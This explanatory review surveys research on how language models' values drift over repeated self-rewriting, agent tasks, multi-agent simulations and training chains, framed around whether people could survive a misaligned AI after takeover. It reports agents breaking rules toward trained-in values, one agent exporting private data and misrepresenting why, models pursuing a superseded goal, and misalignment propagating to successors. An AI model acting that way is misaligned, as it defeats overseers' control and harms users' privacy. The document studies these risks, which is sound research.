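If a misaligned AI spares people at first, their survival depends on it continuing to do so as its goals change. Nobody has observed a powerful AI's goals changing over a long period, but researchers have run current language models for many steps without further training and recorded the values they express. If a model returns to the same values after a disturbance, those values are an attractor, and people could live under an AI that settles on them only if they are human-compatible.

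In most of these experiments, the network stays fixed and only the text it reads changes. That text includes the conversation so far, any notes from earlier steps, and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools for rewriting their own system prompts. Each run began with an empty prompt. In every round, the model drafted a new prompt, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then either adopted it or declared itself finished. When it adopted a prompt, it left a note explaining the change to the next version. Most runs could last up to 20 rounds, and Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101.

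In some runs, the model had no assigned goal and the instructions said that doing nothing was fine. In others, it had to make itself happier, or make itself better, and decide what that meant. Each model did three runs of each kind, for a total of 54.

Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs, counting only the first and last prompts and treating accuracy and transparency as forms of honesty. Helpfulness fell just short because it appeared in only four of GPT-4o's runs. The other three values usually appeared in the first prompt a model wrote, so reaching them didn't take many rounds of rewriting.

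Stroganov also searched the 134 prompts from the runs without a goal for words about domination, manipulation, deception, enslavement and the pursuit of power, and found none. Words about harm appeared in 3 of those 18 runs, always in instructions to avoid or refuse it. A word search can miss a bad goal that the model describes in pleasant language, and 134 prompts are too few to rule out rare events. If each rewrite had a one in 1,000 chance of introducing a goal of domination, the 134 prompts would have only about a 13% chance of including one, but an AI that rewrote itself 10,000 times would almost certainly acquire such a goal.

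In 22 of the 54 runs, a later prompt also left out at least one of four core groups of values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and admitting uncertainty) that an earlier one had included. The Claude models dropped values by shortening their prompts. One run of Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." GPT-4o and Gemini-3 Pro instead kept replacing old terms with new ones. But a value that disappears from the prompt may still be present in the network. Sonnet tested its eight-word prompt in more than 15 scenarios and found no abilities that it had lost.

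To measure how consistently each model reached the same values, Stroganov divided the number of values that two final prompts shared by the number that appeared in either. This overlap averaged 0.59 for two runs of the same model and 0.48 for runs of different models. If every prompt mentioned eight values, two runs of the same model would share about six, and runs of different models would share about five. The difference is too large to be luck, but each model's tendency to reach its own set of values is modest.

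An attractor can also be a loop. In one run in which Gemini-3 Pro tried to make itself happier, it named itself the Weaver, the Gardener and the Prism, among other characters, and returned to most of them every four or five rounds. Each new character criticised the one before. The Gardener, for example, objected that the Weaver's tapestry was beautiful but dead. An AI whose values cycled like this might repeatedly adopt human-compatible goals and then abandon them, which would not keep people alive.

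The user also appeared in only 31% of prompts from the runs about the model's own happiness, compared with 99% from the runs about improvement. Most models in the happiness runs stopped mentioning the user, but they referred to humans in general about as often as before, and none turned against people. After an AI takeover, this kind of neglect might be a greater danger to people than malice.

### Knowing when to stop

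A model that declares itself finished has frozen its prompt, at least for that run. The models differed greatly in how readily they did this:

| Model | Runs in which it declared itself finished | Share of its own drafts it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 16% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 44% |
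| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 4% |

The Claude models stopped after about three rounds on average, usually because they had found no evidence that another change would help. So how long the drift lasts may depend on the AI's habits as well as its ability to protect its goals. An AI like GPT-4o would keep changing itself long after it could have stopped.

Stroganov then checked whether the later changes mattered. For a sample of rewrites, he generated answers to the same question under the old and new prompts and had the model pick the better one without knowing which was which. He counted a preference only if it stayed the same when he swapped the order. GPT-4o's answers were indistinguishable in all 20 comparisons, which ranged from its first rewrite to its 96th. In one rewrite, GPT-4o mostly replaced words such as "Enhanced" with words such as "Unbounded" and called the result a "remarkable evolution".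 GPT-5.1's rewrites made its answers worse in 8 of 18 comparisons and better in 3.

The judge, GPT-4o, had also written the prompts, so a different judge might have seen differences it missed. The result still matters because an AI that wants to guard its goals has to notice when a change has altered them. Stroganov searched 631 of the models' notes on their attempts at improvement for phrases about random variation or repeated tests, and read every match. He found no case where a model considered that a difference between two answers might be due to chance.

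The study has other limits. Stroganov did only three runs of each kind, and the companies may add hidden instructions that he couldn't see. The values are ones that the models wrote down, and he did not test whether the models acted on them. He also discloses that Claude helped write the paper.

### Imposed values that fade

In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) tested how long an imposed value lasts. They told two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B, to answer as a person who strongly values or strongly rejects benevolence, which psychologists define as concern for the welfare of people close to oneself. They gave this instruction only at the start of the conversation, then asked 100 questions in random order. A judge model scored each answer from −10 to +10 by ranking it against reference texts with known scores. The researchers ran each version 50 times.

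The kind character and the rejection of benevolence both faded toward neutral over the 100 turns, and the rejection faded slightly faster. A pull toward an attractor would look like this, but because the kind character also faded, this is weak evidence of a pull toward kindness.

The scores may also have settled near neutral more because of the questions than because of the models. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues found that answers to questions with little bearing on a value scored near neutral even without any instruction. The models were also playing a role, and drifting out of a role over a long run doesn't mean their values changed.

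Models vary a lot in how far they move in the first place. Of ten models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Phi-4 hardly shifted when researchers told them to reject benevolence, while Grok-4, Gemma-3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 shifted a great deal. Given a choice between giving to charity and buying a luxury, Claude declined to play the selfish character, and Grok-4 kept the money.

### Agents that drift from their instructions

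Other researchers study agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. In 2025, Rauno Arike and colleagues built a simulated stock market in which a model runs a fund. Its system prompt sets a goal, such as maximizing profit, while news and messages from coworkers push it toward an opposing one, such as cutting emissions. The researchers found that models drifted from the goal in their system prompt, mainly because they copied the pattern of their earlier steps.

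Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the simulation with newer models. If an agent invests its whole budget, their drift score is the share of the money in the wrong kind of stock, so a score of 0.25 means a quarter of the fund is invested against the agent's goal. The older GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the scores of all the newer models stayed close to zero for 30 steps.

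Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over a fund from GPT-4o-mini, which had drifted from its goal over 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Models that reason before answering did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal.

In a harder version, the fund had to cut emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit, and the new model took over from GPT-4o-mini ten steps after the switch. Most models recognised the goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but they didn't sell the stocks the fund already held. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected this within ten steps. A successor AI that no longer cared about wire might similarly leave its predecessor's wire factories running.

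Some models also stuck to their own past behaviour. When the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to emissions after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Sonnet switched to the new goal when it reasoned first. This inertia helps both good and bad values last, and it would make an AI's records of its own conduct a source of stability independent of human writing.

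These experiments were small, with ten runs of each kind, and a second simulation, set in a hospital emergency room, gave somewhat different results. The agents also drifted from a goal that someone had assigned them, which they may hold much less firmly than goals learned in training.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence about learned goals. The study had three coding agents do 12 programming tasks in a row under a rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. In some runs, comments in the code urged the agent to break the rule. When the rule was to skip a security check to save time, GPT-5 mini obeyed at first but broke the rule in every run by the ninth task. It showed no such trend when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed.

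GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved similarly on privacy. Under pressure, they broke a rule that told them to export people's data with names attached, but they almost never broke a rule that told them to remove the names. Random drift would have produced about as many violations of one rule as of the other. These agents drifted toward values they had probably picked up in training.

The third agent, Grok Code Fast 1, showed the opposite pattern. Although it had a rule to protect privacy, it sometimes exported the full records and told the user it was doing so to preserve the data. Saebo and colleagues suggest it may have had weaker safety training.

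If agents drift toward whatever values training instilled, whether the drift helps or hurts people should depend on how well the training went. A model that had learned to want power would then gradually abandon a rule that told it to share control. The experiment covered only three pairs of values, all related to safety, in small programs where each task required a yes-or-no choice.

### Societies of simulated people

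Values could also change as AIs talk to each other. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) based 1,238 characters on real respondents to the World Values Survey and had language models play them. Each character had a position on two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression. The characters held about 3,900 conversations on topics such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age. After each conversation, the character kept a summary that included any change in its views.

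Another model judged which values each character expressed, so the percentages are approximate:

| Model | Characters that expressed their assigned values at the start | Characters whose values changed later | Characters with both traditional and survival values, assigned | Same, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 1.9% | 10% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 3.9% | 10% | 37% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32% | 6.4% | 10% | 39% |

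Most of the change happened at the start, and few characters drifted after their first two conversations, but the simulated population still ended up far from the one the researchers had specified. Atif and colleagues suggest that describing a person isn't enough to override what a model learned in training. When they removed details such as age, job and religion and gave only the values, GPT-4o's share of faithful characters rose to 71% and Gemini's to 68%.

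The characters ended up in a surprising place, roughly the opposite corner of the map from the Western, educated and liberal views that earlier studies found when they put survey questions to models directly. The topics in the simulation were mostly about work and money, which may have drawn out worries about security. If so, the values a model settles on depend on what it is doing at the time. An AI running mines and power plants could settle on different values from one answering people's questions, even if the two had the same training.

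Moderate positions were especially hard to maintain. Characters assigned a middle position on both scales made up 20% of the population, but by the end only 7% to 13% of characters held that position. An AI whose concern for people was one moderate preference among many might also struggle to keep it, though playing a character is very different from having values of one's own.

### Models that talk to copies of themselves

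The best-known example of a model settling into a particular state comes from the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's report on its testing of the model. Anthropic had two copies of the model talk to each other without a set task. Nearly all the conversations turned to consciousness and the copies' own existence. By 30 turns, most had moved on to themes of cosmic unity, often with effusive thanks, some Sanskrit, or nearly empty replies. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not deliberately trained the model to behave this way. The same state appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests in which the model had been given a task, sometimes a harmful one.

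A small bias can produce a large effect like this if every reply adds to it. If each copy answers 10% more warmly than the last message, the conversation is about 17 times as warm after 30 turns. The state is an attractor in conversation, but it is a poor guide to how the model would use power, because two copies absorbed in mutual gratitude might leave people alone or might let the power stations break down.

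In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez, Kovač and colleagues studied how changes to a text build up as it passes along a chain of models. Each model received a text, wrote a new version and passed that to the next. The researchers tracked how positive, toxic, difficult and long the texts were, and found that these properties tended toward particular levels. This tendency was stronger when the instructions were open-ended, and stronger for toxicity than for length.

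These chains are a form of iterated learning. The effect of open-ended instructions fits Griffiths and Kalish's theory, in which the prior has more influence when the material is ambiguous. But the models in these chains pass texts to one another, and their weights do not change.

### The same network at every step

Much of the stability in all of these experiments may come from the network being fixed. The same trained network writes the first system prompt and the tenth, so training influences every round equally strongly. If an AI kept learning from experience, or trained successors, the network itself would change.

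Stroganov has some direct evidence that the values came from the network. He asked five of the models about their values without any rewriting and compared their answers with their final prompts. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's. The runs therefore mostly brought out what the companies had already trained into the models.

Encouragingly, commercial assistants left to rewrite their own instructions did not drift toward strange goals, as some might have if their values had changed at random. But companies had already put great effort into making these models honest and helpful. A misaligned AI would start from a network that training had shaped badly, and the same stability would preserve its faults.

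### Starting from a misaligned model

A few researchers have started from models that they had made misaligned on purpose. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art and similar matters. The researchers collected this model's descriptions of itself and trained the original, well-behaved model on them. The resulting model also became misaligned, at a slightly higher rate than the model that had written the descriptions. The increase appeared more in its actions as an agent than in what it said. Training on the original model's self-descriptions had no similar effect.

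This is one step in a chain of successors, and the misalignment didn't fade, even though the new model had been pretrained on the same human writing as any other version of GPT-4.1. One step can't show where a longer chain would go. The researchers also chose the training material, and an AI that was free to choose might use something else.

*Emergent Alignment* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. Researchers saved copies of a model at various stages as narrow training made it misaligned. They trained each copy with a prompt that made it assess its own answers against Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which put avoiding harm to humans first. Every copy returned to aligned behaviour. Prompts based on what Jesus would do, or what a reasonable, law-abiding person would do, had similar results.

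The misaligned copies could evidently still tell right from wrong by human standards, so a misaligned AI may keep the knowledge it would need to improve through reflection. But the researchers asked the question and did the training, and an AI that liked its own goals would have no reason to ask itself what Jesus would do. The paper also notes that further experiments are needed to find where the method fails.

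*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related test of whether a model given misaligned values will pass its goals on to later sessions without being told to.

### A test of where misaligned values go

An experiment on whether misaligned models' values drift toward or away from human-compatible goals would follow such models over many generations without steering the change. Researchers would start with several kinds of small model, such as one that behaves like a villain, one fixated on scores, one with an odd goal like making wire, and an ordinary assistant for comparison. In some chains, the model would only continue working, with notes from earlier sessions. In others, it would examine and rewrite its own instructions. In the rest, each model would produce the training examples for its successor, which would start from a network pretrained either on human writing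 or on text by earlier models in the chain.

The rival views predict different results:

| View | What the chains should do |
|---|---|
| Drift is a random walk | Spread apart from each other, in no common direction |
| Human writing pulls values back | Approach the same mix of values from every start, but only if successors pretrain on human text |
| Reflection brings values together | Approach each other when models examine and revise their values |
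| Moral facts draw capable minds | Approach each other more closely as the models become more capable, even with little moral writing in their training |
| Competition decides | Come to share whatever values help a chain grow, if the chains compete for computing power |
| Agents guard their goals | Stay near where they started |

The chains would have to be long. In the earlier example with two sets of values, a return toward humane values could take more than 100 generations if each AI passed on its values very accurately. In an experiment that stopped after ten generations, a slow return could look like no return.

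It would also need about 90 chains of each kind to have a good chance of telling a 50% rate of human-compatible outcomes from a 30% rate. Stroganov's study had three runs of each kind. Training examples would also have to match in length, because differences in length distorted the first results in *An Emergent Mirage*. In the same work, changes inside the network didn't reliably coincide with changes in behaviour, so researchers would have to judge each generation by what it did when kindness meant giving something up, using tests that hadn't appeared in the chain's training.

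Even then, small models in a laboratory would not be in the position of an AI that has taken over and no longer needs anyone's approval. Researchers could get a little closer by giving each chain control of a simulated economy whose people produce nothing the AI wants, and counting the generations until one stops feeding them.
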